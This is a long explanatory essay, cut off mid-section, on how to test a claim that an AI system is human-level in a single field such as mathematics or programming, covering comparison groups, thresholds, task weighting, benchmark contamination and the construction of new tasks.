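# Declaring AI human-level in one domain: tests on new tasks against human baselines, and the case of mathematics and programming

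## What it means to call an AI human-level in one domain

Calling an artificial intelligence (AI) system human-level in one domain means claiming that it performs as well as a specified group of people across a field such as mathematics or programming, regardless of its ability in other fields. Researchers test this claim by giving the system and people the same tasks and comparing their scores. The tasks must be new, meaning that the system could not have seen their solutions or close variants in training. The same system can pass or fail depending on how researchers define the field, which people they choose for comparison, and how close the scores must be.

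### One task, one field, all cognitive work

People often use the same words to make broad and narrow claims about AI systems. The narrowest claims concern a single task, and chess is the usual example. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could not readily apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming, as Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. A claim about chess is fairly easy to settle because the rules determine who has won and a rating system already ranks human players by strength.

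Calling an AI human-level in a domain is a larger claim than calling it human-level at one task. Mathematicians prove theorems, look for counterexamples, calculate, check colleagues' arguments, and decide which conjectures are worth a year of work. A system that solves competition problems as well as a gold medallist is impressive at one part of that work, but calling it human-level in mathematics means that it matches mathematicians at the other parts too.

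The broadest claim is that an AI is human-level in all cognitive work, and a system that satisfies it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The engineers' association IEEE, on its topic page *Artificial general intelligence*, describes the goal as a machine whose competence transfers across arbitrary tasks and domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems on ten "cognitive domains". OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weakness in long-term memory storage. The ten domains are mental faculties such as reasoning, memory and perception, whereas a claim that AI is human-level in one domain is about a field of work.

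Several authors have ranked such claims by the breadth of the domain. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, reproduces a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. At the lowest level, an agent masters one specific task, such as a single game. At the next, it masters a closely related set of tasks with a common structure and objective, such as board games. The top two levels cover the majority of human cognitive domains and then all of them. Mathematics and programming fit this scale awkwardly. Mathematics, for example, is broader than board games, since refuting a conjecture and explaining a proof to students hardly share an objective, but it is nowhere near a majority of human cognitive domains.

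Experts have mistaken skill in one domain for a sign of general intelligence before, and a 2013 post on definitions of AGI by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collects examples. Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very near. Machines went on to beat every human player, but general intelligence did not follow. Newell's group had allowed that there might be a trick to chess that was to human thought what the wheel is to the leg, though they saw no sign of one. Similarly, a system may have a trick for competition problems that is of little use in the rest of mathematics.

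### Why "AGI in a domain" is a contested phrase

A system that matched people across all of mathematics might be called "AGI in mathematics", meaning that it is general within that field but not outside it. That is close to a contradiction under the IEEE definition, where generality means carrying competence from one setting into another without retraining for the task. Under that definition, a system that works only in mathematics is narrow, however good it is.

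Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, criticize the word "general" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people are not general either, because evolution fitted them to a limited range of tasks. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, plays badly compared with an ordinary modern chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain is general in principle, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. The two sides disagree about whether to judge generality with unlimited resources or with the ones people actually have. A claim about a single field probably does not require settling this, because "human-level across mathematics" leaves out the word "general" and keeps everything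 that anyone can test.

The term "human-level" rightly implies breadth. A system that is human-level in mathematics would have to handle kinds of problems its developers never had in mind, which is a reason to test it on new tasks from across the field.

Calling an AI human-level in one domain also assumes that the domain has clear boundaries, but a question in one domain can require knowledge from another. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, a critique of the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for conversation programs, distinguishes limiting the domain of a conversation from limiting the task. Each conversation in that competition had a set topic. A judge asked the Shakespeare expert why people had been calling Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The question is about Shakespeare, but answering it also requires some knowledge of American politics. Programming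 has the same problem, since a person who writes payroll software needs to know some tax law.

### Feigenbaum's judges

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University became known for expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge of a narrow area. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he began by criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He argued that human intelligence has many dimensions, and the judge has to combine them all into one verdict about humanness. A machine that could create physical theories as well as Einstein but handled ordinary language poorly would fail. Feigenbaum called such a machine partially intelligent and wanted a test for the depth of its reasoning.

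In his proposal, the organisers choose three fields from natural science, engineering or medicine, for instance astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, one member of the US National Academies plays against the computer and another acts as judge. The judge, who does not know which player is which, poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers may restrict the exchange to the jargon of the field, so that skill in everyday language does not affect the result, and they can repeat the game with other pairs of Academy members. The computer meets the challenge if the judge in one of the three fields cannot reliably tell which player it is.

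Feigenbaum's proposal improved on a general conversation by naming the field and the people and using an expert judge. Its basic fault is that it measures how closely a machine resembles a human expert rather than how good its work is. A machine can therefore fail by being too good, and Feigenbaum himself saw that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to spot because it would offer theories that no human had reached. Each judge also invents the questions, so different judges run different tests. The Academy member serves as a foil, and nobody records how many problems that person solved. The proposal also doesn't specify how much questioning is enough. A judge who asks three questions will often fail to separate two competent players, while one who asks three hundred may be able to separate the same two.

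Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2022) repaired the main fault in *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*. In their version a lead expert sends out tasks, and chance decides whether a human expert or the AI system solves each one. The lead expert accepts or rejects every solution under written guidelines, without knowing that a machine is involved at all. The results are two acceptance rates:

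- p_S = the system's accepted solutions ÷ the tasks it received
- p_E = the human expert's accepted solutions ÷ the tasks that person received

If p_S is far below p_E, the system is worse than the expert; if the two are about equal, it performs like the expert; if p_S is far above p_E, it is superhuman, and being too good no longer counts against it. The lead expert need not be able to solve the tasks, only to evaluate solutions, however long that takes. The meaning of "about equal" remains open, which Saralajew and colleagues accept, since they describe their framework as an assessment, not a test that anyone can pass.

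Feigenbaum also mentions an older comparison. In the late 1950s, Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in plane geometry did better on a standardized test than any of the thousands of high-school students who took it. The claim was small, but this was the better measurement because everyone did the same tasks and the students had scores.

### Nilsson's jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test", which the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His examples, taken from an American job register, include computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson was interested in human-level AI as a whole, but saying that a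 machine can do one of these jobs is a claim about a single domain. It is also a claim about work that people will pay for, which a machine that converses like a person may not be able to do.

Nilsson did not say whether an employer, a customer or a licensing board should decide if a machine does a job "acceptably", and his test includes no tasks or human scores. The fraction also depends on how the register divides up work, since a dishwasher and a programmer count as one job each. MIRI reports that he later relaxed the test to require only that a machine be able to do a job, not that anyone has automated it, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway.

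MIRI suggested completing the idea with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial licence. This would supply tasks and a pass mark, but examiners design such exams for people and can leave untested many abilities they assume people have. David Rein of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, similarly said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* in early 2025 that a system that passes the bar exam may still fall short of expert performance in messy real conditions.

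### The six parts of a testable claim

Feigenbaum and Nilsson each specified some parts of the claim and left others to the tester's judgment. Critics of AGI definitions have identified the same gaps. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), whose *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* grades systems separately on performance and breadth, observe that a definition based on what people can typically do leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds the conditions of access and effort to these open questions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition, because there is no standard distribution of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources.

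That objection is strong against a theory of general intelligence but much weaker against a claim about one field, because people can measure a sociological comparison once they have written down its six terms. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of these terms for mathematics.

| Part | What the claim has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Which kinds of work count, and where the field ends | Proving, refuting and checking statements in all main branches of pure mathematics |
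| Reference group | Which people the system has to match | Mathematicians with a doctorate and a research post |
| Task source | Who supplies the tasks, and why they are new to the system | 200 problems that specialists write for this test and keep private |
| Conditions | Time, tools, attempts and spending | Two days per problem, any software, one submitted answer |
| Scoring | Who or what decides that an answer is right | Two referees who do not know whether a person or a machine wrote it |
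| Decision rule | Which result confirms the claim | A success rate no more than five percentage points below the mathematicians' average |

The figures behind a headline like "AI beats mathematicians" can all be accurate and still not establish whether the system is human-level in mathematics. In a hypothetical test, a company's system solves 25 of 30 problems, while twelve mathematicians solve 18 on average. All 30 problems come from student competitions, which are only one part of mathematics. The mathematicians may be professors or first-year graduate students, and they may not have seen a competition problem in twenty years. The problems may have been on the internet for months. The mathematicians may have had an afternoon with pen and paper, while the system made a thousand attempts at each problem and submitted the best. The graders may have checked only the final answers and not the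 arguments. The system also beat only the average score, since the best of the twelve mathematicians solved 27 problems.

Adams and colleagues gave the practical reason for spelling all this out in advance. Otherwise, a team may produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers can hardly repeat or compare with anything. As Aguilera Briones says, a standard is less independent when it is written by a company that profits from a positive result, though that does not make it wrong. The same is true of a safety standard written by the firm that has to meet it.

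### The basic vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and outsiders use to compare AI systems, much as schools use an exam to compare students. It often has no human reference group, and it almost never includes a rule for deciding whether a system is human-level.

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a system's training data. A contaminated system may be recalling answers, in which case its score reveals little about how it would do on new tasks. The main defence is to use held-out tasks, which the test's owners keep private so that no developer can train or tune a system on them. This defence is weaker if a developer has access to the tasks. When OpenAI's o3 model solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, Science News reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's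 development and had access to the test problems while it was building o3. Outsiders therefore lacked the best assurance that the problems had not shaped the model, although access alone does not prove that they had.

The human baseline is the measured performance of a sample of the reference group on the same tasks under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls for people and systems to get the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and external tools. It recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That sample suits a claim about general cognition, but it would set far too low a standard for a claim about research mathematics.

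The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. One harness may let a model run its own code and keep notes, and another may allow it only a single reply, so a score always measures the model and the harness together. Spending also affects the score. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, o3 cost about $30 per task in an efficient mode and, according to Science News, could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

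Mathematics and programming also have automatic checkers, which most fields lack. A software test suite, for example, runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Code that passes behaves correctly on those inputs, but it may still fail on others or be too tangled for colleagues to maintain.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks whether every step of a formally written proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. When it accepts a proof, a mistake in the reasoning is very unlikely. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant, because Lean only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written.

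## Defining the domain, the comparison group and the threshold

Before writing any problems, a tester has to define the domain, the comparison group and the threshold, which is the level of human performance the system must reach.

### Listing the activities and weighting them

Mathematicians prove or refute given statements, check proofs and find conjectures. They also build theory, by inventing definitions and general results that make later problems manageable, and explain their work to students and colleagues. Morris and colleagues warn against testing only the work that is easiest to mark, which in mathematics is proving given statements. They want test tasks to resemble work that people value, even if testers have to give up measures that are easy to automate.

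Published frameworks define mathematics quite differently. *A Definition of AGI* divides mathematical ability into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Its sample questions include counting Janet's pens after she buys some more and, at a harder level, finding the constant that makes an integral equal to one. A system can get full marks without proposing a conjecture. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* spreads mathematics over several headings. It puts arithmetic and algebra under reasoning and the solving of mathematical problems under problem solving, while the discovery of new knowledge is a separate entry that covers all of science. Programming is also split, with reading code under perception, writing it under generation, and designing algorithms under problem solving. To judge either field as a whole, a tester has to combine results from several headings.

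Once the list exists, somebody has to decide how much each activity counts. The invented scores below are percentages of the available marks.

| Activity | Weight | System | Mathematicians' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving or refuting given statements | 40% | 90 | 60 |
| Checking proofs | 20% | 85 | 65 |
| Finding conjectures | 15% | 30 | 60 |
| Building theory | 15% | 20 | 50 |
| Explaining | 10% | 60 | 70 |
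| **Total with these weights** | | **66.5** | **60.5** |
| **Total with equal weights** | | **57** | **61** |

The system beats the mathematicians with the first set of weights and loses to them with equal weights, even though the answers are the same. Testers could base the weights on how mathematicians spend their working hours, which would favour explaining, because many of them teach. They could also ask mathematicians which activities matter most to the field, which would probably give theory more weight. I know of no neutral way to choose between these methods, so testers need to record the weights and their reason for them before the results are in.

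Testers can also avoid much of the problem by requiring a minimum score in every activity. *A Definition of AGI* points out that a system could score 90% on the paper's overall measure with zero for long-term memory storage and still be badly impaired, so it recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total. The system in the table has a similar defect that an average hides, because it is excellent at proving results but poor at choosing what to prove.

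Any practical test will omit some activities, most likely theory-building, because mathematicians may need years to find out whether a new definition was worth having. This omission is acceptable if the testers narrow the claim to match, for instance to "human-level at proving and checking given statements", and they should do so before they see the scores. Aguilera Briones gives a low mark for generality to any definition that lets a claimant select or adjust the tasks when making the claim. Testers can still keep adding new tasks, as Morris and colleagues want, if they announce the additions and apply them to later systems.

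### Percentiles of skilled adults

The best-known scale for the threshold is Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It uses percentiles, so a system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the comparison group. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" (formerly "Virtuoso") at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems are classed separately as general or narrow, where narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. Among narrow systems, Deep Blue is Exceptional and the modern chess program Stockfish is Superhuman.

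A claim about one field belongs in the narrow column, though mathematics is broad for something "clearly scoped". The two columns also allow a system's level in one field to differ from its overall level. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models to be Competent at simple coding but only Emerging in mathematics and Emerging overall.

For every level above Emerging, the comparison group consists only of adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends this choice by pointing out that employers fill most jobs with people who specialise in them, not people picked at random. That seems right for any claim about work. But "has the skill" can describe groups of very different ability. People who have passed a university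 course in proofs and people who have published a theorem can all write proofs, but the median (the score that half the group reaches) would be far higher in the second group. "Competent in mathematics" could therefore describe two systems of very different strength, so the tester still has to specify the group.

Morris and colleagues also leave the required breadth open. They expect that a general system would have to reach a given level on a very high share of tasks, but probably not all, since people's abilities also vary across tasks. They also distinguish performance on a test from performance in use. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but in practice it may only be Competent because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best work. A mathematical system that needs a professor to phrase every question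 has the same weakness, so a claim about its level should include who operated it.

### A representative sample of adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 paper from another Google DeepMind group, defines its comparison group as a representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education. The sample is representative so that testers see the full range of human ability. It is limited to adults with this education because real situations also call for knowledge that people acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

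Testers give each person and each AI system an overall score for each of ten cognitive faculties, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each. A system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample in each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, but the group asks for further scrutiny even then, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. The group considered a stricter threshold, requiring the system to equal the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

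Ranking a system by percentile in a sample of adults works well when most people can do some of the tasks, but it works poorly for research mathematics. Suppose that 95 out of 100 adults solve none of 200 research problems. A system that solves two of them has outperformed at least 95% of the sample while failing the other 198. The percentile is correct, but it mostly reflects how few people study mathematics at that level. The sample would also contain almost no research mathematicians, so the percentile could hardly distinguish a good system from an excellent one.

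### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, takes its ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points. The paper reports these profiles for two OpenAI models:

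| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The totals count points on specified tasks, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean that it outperforms 57% of adults. *A Definition of AGI* explains that a full score represents a well-educated adult who is highly proficient in everything it tests, which is more than a college degree implies. In August 2026 the paper's website still showed only these two models, so the profiles don't cover later ones.

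Mathematics is one of the two abilities in which GPT-5 got full marks. GPT-4 got full marks in arithmetic, half marks in algebra and probability, and none in geometry or calculus. In the commentary *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025), one of whom co-authored the paper, write that language models now broadly match or exceed most well-educated people at reading, writing and mathematics. They see the remaining gaps mainly in vision and continual learning.

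So by October 2025 an AI was already human-level in mathematics by a published standard. I think the claim is reasonable within its limits, since most well-educated adults would struggle with the integral. But the test covers only five areas, roughly what a strong student has learned by the end of secondary school. A research mathematician would also get full marks, so the test cannot separate GPT-5 from professional mathematicians. Programming is not among the ten abilities, and the paper deliberately leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how.

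### Rescaling scores to the world population

All these comparisons depend on who takes the test. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticize testers for often using whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers, and calling the result "human". They try to put every result on a scale based on the whole world population.

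They begin with questions from five public sources for which they know how many people answered correctly, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS and a set of reasoning tests called ICAR. A language model rates how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as attention or knowledge, from level 0 upwards. Language models also receive the question, a description of the people who took it, their success rate and a description of the target population. They then estimate what share of that population would succeed, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school. A formula turns the estimated share p into a level of difficulty:

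L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that 10% of the world could answer is at level 1, and one that 1% could answer is at level 2. Unlike percentiles, this scale clearly separates abilities within the top 1%. A task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3, and a task that one in a hundred thousand can do is at level 5.

Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world on these questions, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or younger people, and had them predict the rate for everyone who took the test. The adjustment helped on ICAR, where the predictions were off by three to four percentage points on average, compared with about seven for the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The adjustment seems to have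 made the estimates worse there, since the predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates.

The other main finding is that the same level meant different things on different scales. Romero and colleagues had started with a base of 10 for every scale, but the estimated base was about 5 for knowledge and about 32 for volume, which is how much material a task involves. Level 3 therefore corresponds to about one person in 130 for knowledge and about one in 33,000 for volume. For comprehension the base was near 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly more difficult for people. After recalibration, current AI systems ranked higher relative to people in knowledge than on the other scales.

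The method could be useful for comparing results from tests with different human samples, but I would not rely on it for a claim about advanced mathematics. Its questions come largely from school assessments and short reasoning tests, which provide little evidence of how many people could prove a research-level lemma. Romero and colleagues also acknowledge that language models have Western and English-speaking biases, and their errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance. Even if we could estimate the world population's scores accurately, it would be the wrong comparison group for most claims about professional work.

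### One score, four verdicts

Suppose a system solves 62% of the problems in a new mathematics test, and four groups of people take the same test. The table gives invented scores for each group, and the verdicts use the Competent and Expert thresholds from Levels of AGI.

| Comparison group | Median | 90th percentile | Verdict on a system with 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated adults | 4% | 15% | Expert |
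| Mathematics students | 31% | 52% | Expert |
| PhD mathematicians outside their speciality | 55% | 71% | Competent |
| Specialists in the field of each problem | 78% | 91% | Below Competent |

A press release could correctly state that the system is better at mathematics than nine out of ten educated people, and a sceptic could correctly reply that it does worse than a typical expert. The comparison with educated adults is the least informative, because a system scoring 16% would have led to the same conclusion.

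The comparison group should depend on the purpose of the claim. A university that wants an assistant for undergraduate exercises can compare the system with its students. A journal that wants to use it to referee papers needs to compare it with specialists, because it would replace them. Someone studying whether AI could speed up research might care most about mathematicians working outside their speciality, since researchers often ask colleagues with general training for help.

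The row for specialists has a complication that is easy to miss. If the test covers ten branches of mathematics equally, no single mathematician is a specialist in all of them. The 78% belongs to a team in which each member answers only the problems in his or her own branch. One mathematician working alone would be a specialist for a tenth of the problems and an outsider for the rest. Treating the medians as averages, that person's expected score is

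0.1 × 78% + 0.9 × 55% = 57.3%

The system is therefore better than a typical mathematician across the whole test, and worse than a typical specialist in each branch (assuming it is about equally good at all of them). In the parallel case, *A Definition of AGI* uses the individual as the comparison and excludes a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge and skills. I think the individual is also the fairer comparison when "human-level" describes a field as a whole. But for a company that can hire a specialist for each problem, the team is the right comparison.

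The choice of percentile also depends on the purpose. The median is a natural choice for testing whether a system can do ordinary work in a field. The 90th percentile suits jobs where people already seek out the best, such as checking a proof on which many other results depend. A threshold at the 99th percentile, or at the level of the best person alive, supports a more dramatic claim, but it requires a much larger human sample, and nearly every human mathematician would fall short of it. In programming, researchers also use thresholds that are not percentiles, based on the length of the tasks a system can complete.

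### Adjudicating between rival definitions

When two definitions give different verdicts on the same system, more test results will not settle which definition to use. Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for this situation in June 2026. It marks each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Can competent people turn it into a test and agree on the outcome?
- Does it require breadth, with the areas fixed in advance?
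- Does it say whether the system has to set its own goals?
- Does it specify the standard or the group of people for comparison?
- Does the rule keep its meaning over time, so that nobody can alter the threshold once results are in?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise it. The procedure does not add up the marks, because a total would hide disagreements that the procedure should show.

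Aguilera Briones rated five families of definitions, using one example of each, and none rated high on every criterion. Levels of AGI rated high for breadth and for its position on autonomy, and partial on the rest. *A Definition of AGI* rated high for testability, breadth and its comparison group. The popular idea that AGI means outperforming people at many tasks received one partial rating and four low ones.

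He then applied all the definitions to a single claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Under the popular definition, the claim can be confirmed if one accepts the choice of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* rejects it, because that paper uses the same well-educated adult but requires parity across all ten abilities. Levels of AGI places the systems only at Emerging, and a definition based on replacing workers can't settle the claim without evidence from the labour market. These verdicts rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, so they don't describe the systems of late 2026, but they differ because the definitions differ, and would still differ with newer sources.

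The criteria apply to a single field with little change. Breadth means coverage of the listed activities. Autonomy also matters, because a system that only answers set questions has not shown that it can choose a research problem. Anyone claiming human-level performance in "mathematics" should specify whether that includes choosing problems.

The procedure does not identify a single best definition, but it shows that the choice depends on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones designed his marks for public verdicts that trigger regulations or contractual rights, where a premature "yes" is harmful. A definition meant to give early warning of danger should tolerate false alarms, and one meant for forecasting should stay close to measurable trends. He chose the definitions and gave the marks alone, and he says that independent evaluators still have to test whether they would reach the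 same results.

### Is every threshold arbitrary?

One could object that the choice of threshold is arbitrary, however carefully it is made. A system doesn't change in any special way when it passes the 50th percentile, and a tester could have picked the 45th or the 60th. The choice between students and specialists as the comparison group seems even more of a problem, since it can decide whether the system passes. On this view, the label "human-level" reflects the tester's preferences much more than the system's abilities.

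No fact about mathematics makes the median of PhD holders the correct threshold, but most useful measures also depend on convention. Romero and colleagues point out that the metre began as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, which people agreed on because it was convenient. A table measured in metres still has a real length. The pass mark in a driving test is a closer comparison. An examiner could move it by a point and no one could prove the new mark wrong. An employer still learns something from knowing that a candidate passed, because the mark was set before the test and everyone understands its purpose.

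Fixing the threshold in advance matters because of what people do otherwise. An enthusiast who sees a score of 62% can pick the students, and a sceptic can pick the specialists. If both had agreed beforehand that the question was whether the system could advise mathematicians outside their speciality, and that the median was good enough, then 62% against 55% would have told them something neither could have arranged. (Whether seven points is a real difference or luck is a matter for the statistics.)

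A threshold fixed in advance can still be a poor one. The research and advisory firm Forrester published a definition of AGI and announced 13 months later, in 2026, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* contrasts this with an industry that keeps extending the definition. Forrester deserves credit for keeping to its definition, but it both wrote the definition and judged that the system met it. It also describes the result as "barely competent", with the system working under close supervision in a specific domain. Someone who expects AGI to work like an experienced colleague learns mainly that Forrester set a lower threshold.

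The objection matters most when a score is close to the threshold. If moving the threshold from the 50th to the 55th percentile would reverse the verdict, the word "human-level" carries little information, and the tester should say so. In the invented example, no sensible change to the threshold would make 62% a poor score among educated adults, whose 90th percentile is 15%. If the tester publishes the full human distribution with the verdict, readers can check this and apply a different percentile without rerunning the test.

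## Building tasks that are new to the system and free of errors

After settling the domain, the comparison group and the threshold, a tester needs tasks that the system has not practised and a correct answer key. Benchmark designers have found both conditions much harder to meet than they expected.

### Why a score on practised tasks reveals little

Chollet (2019) gave the best-known argument for new tasks in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge of the task or by training the system on enough examples. A high score may then reflect this preparation and show little about how the system would handle other tasks.

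Skill at chess suggests broader ability in a person, because the person must have learned the game, and whatever made that possible would have worked for many other skills too. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because its programmers supplied the skill. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

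A claim about one field doesn't need all of this theory. A system that required a million times more practice than a student could still be human-level in mathematics, because the claim concerns only its present ability. Chollet accepts a score on a fixed task as a good measure if that task is all anyone wants from the system. But mathematicians work on unsolved problems, and programmers seldom write the same program twice, so a test of either field is useful only if the score carries over to tasks outside the test. Chollet mentions Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, where the winning models are often too specialised to work on real versions of the problem.

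### Five kinds of new task

Suppose a textbook asks how many ways dominoes can cover a 2-by-10 board and gives the answer, 89, in the back. A tester who wants a newer problem has five options, ordered here from least to most novel.

| Kind of task | Example | What could still help the system | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered version of a known task | The same board, twelve squares long | A memorised method | Keeping the difficulty the same |
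| Task written after the system's training data ends | A problem from last month's competition | Older problems of the same sort | New tasks for each new system |
| Unpublished task | A problem that a mathematician wrote for the test | Techniques in published papers | Experts' fees and secrecy |
| New type of task | Questions about a game with invented rules | Practice at learning rules | Distance from ordinary work in the field |
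| Unsolved problem | An open conjecture | Published partial results | No answer key and no human success rate |

The answer for the longer board is 233. A system that has memorised "89" will get this wrong, but memorising the rule (each answer is the sum of the two before it) is enough to get it right. In 2024, researchers at Apple applied the idea to GSM8K, a public benchmark of school word problems. Their version, GSM-Symbolic, uses templates in which the names and numbers can be changed, and models generally scored lower when the numbers changed. A lower score can be a sign of memorisation, but larger numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

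A task written after a model's training data ends cannot be in that data. This protection depends on the developer giving the right cutoff date, and it lasts only until the next model, whose training data may include the task. It is also incomplete, because people who set competition problems reuse old ideas that may already be in the data.

Unpublished tasks stay new for longer. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the best-known set in mathematics on behalf of the research organisation Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed original problems whose answers a program can check, and reviewers looked for shortcuts, so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Such tasks are expensive. One outsider estimated from Epoch AI's job advertisements that the set cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

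A published technique may be enough to solve an unpublished problem. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, the techniques needed for FrontierMath are often in the literature without the problem's author realising it, so a solver who knows more of the literature has to invent less. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) provides some evidence for this, since ChatGPT Agent, the only system in that analysis with a web search tool, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Relying on the literature seems acceptable for a claim about mathematics, because mathematicians also look things up, but the people in the human baseline then need access to the same papers.

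A new type of task is unfamiliar even in its format. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are designed this way and require only knowledge close to what people have from birth. However, a puzzle format stops being new after its first release, because developers can then prepare their systems for it. A good mathematician may also do badly at an invented game, so tasks of this type can be only a small part of a mathematics test.

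Unsolved problems offer the strongest protection against memorisation because they have no known solution, though a forgotten paper may contain one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Checking written proofs takes much expert labour, so the organisers require proofs in Lean. They took 50 of the formal statements from an existing Google project and used AI to write the other 18, and they warn that some statements may contain errors.

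But unsolved problems are nearly useless for measuring whether a system is human-level. The human success rate on them is zero by definition, so a system that solved one of the 68 would achieve a major result and outscore every living mathematician, yet it might be worse than them at most of what they do. The best tasks for a comparison with people are unpublished ones that at least one person has solved, but these are scarce. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the second batch of First Proof, a research-level test, had only ten questions.

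### Detecting contamination

Testers who use public tasks have to check whether those tasks were in a system's training data. One way is to write a second set of equal difficulty and compare the scores. Researchers at the data company Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new problems than on the old ones. The strongest models of the time scored about the same on both, so although they had probably seen the old problems in training too, their scores did not depend on it.

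A second way is to ask the model what it remembers. OpenAI tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. The human programmers' repair is the reference solution. Both the projects and the benchmark are public.

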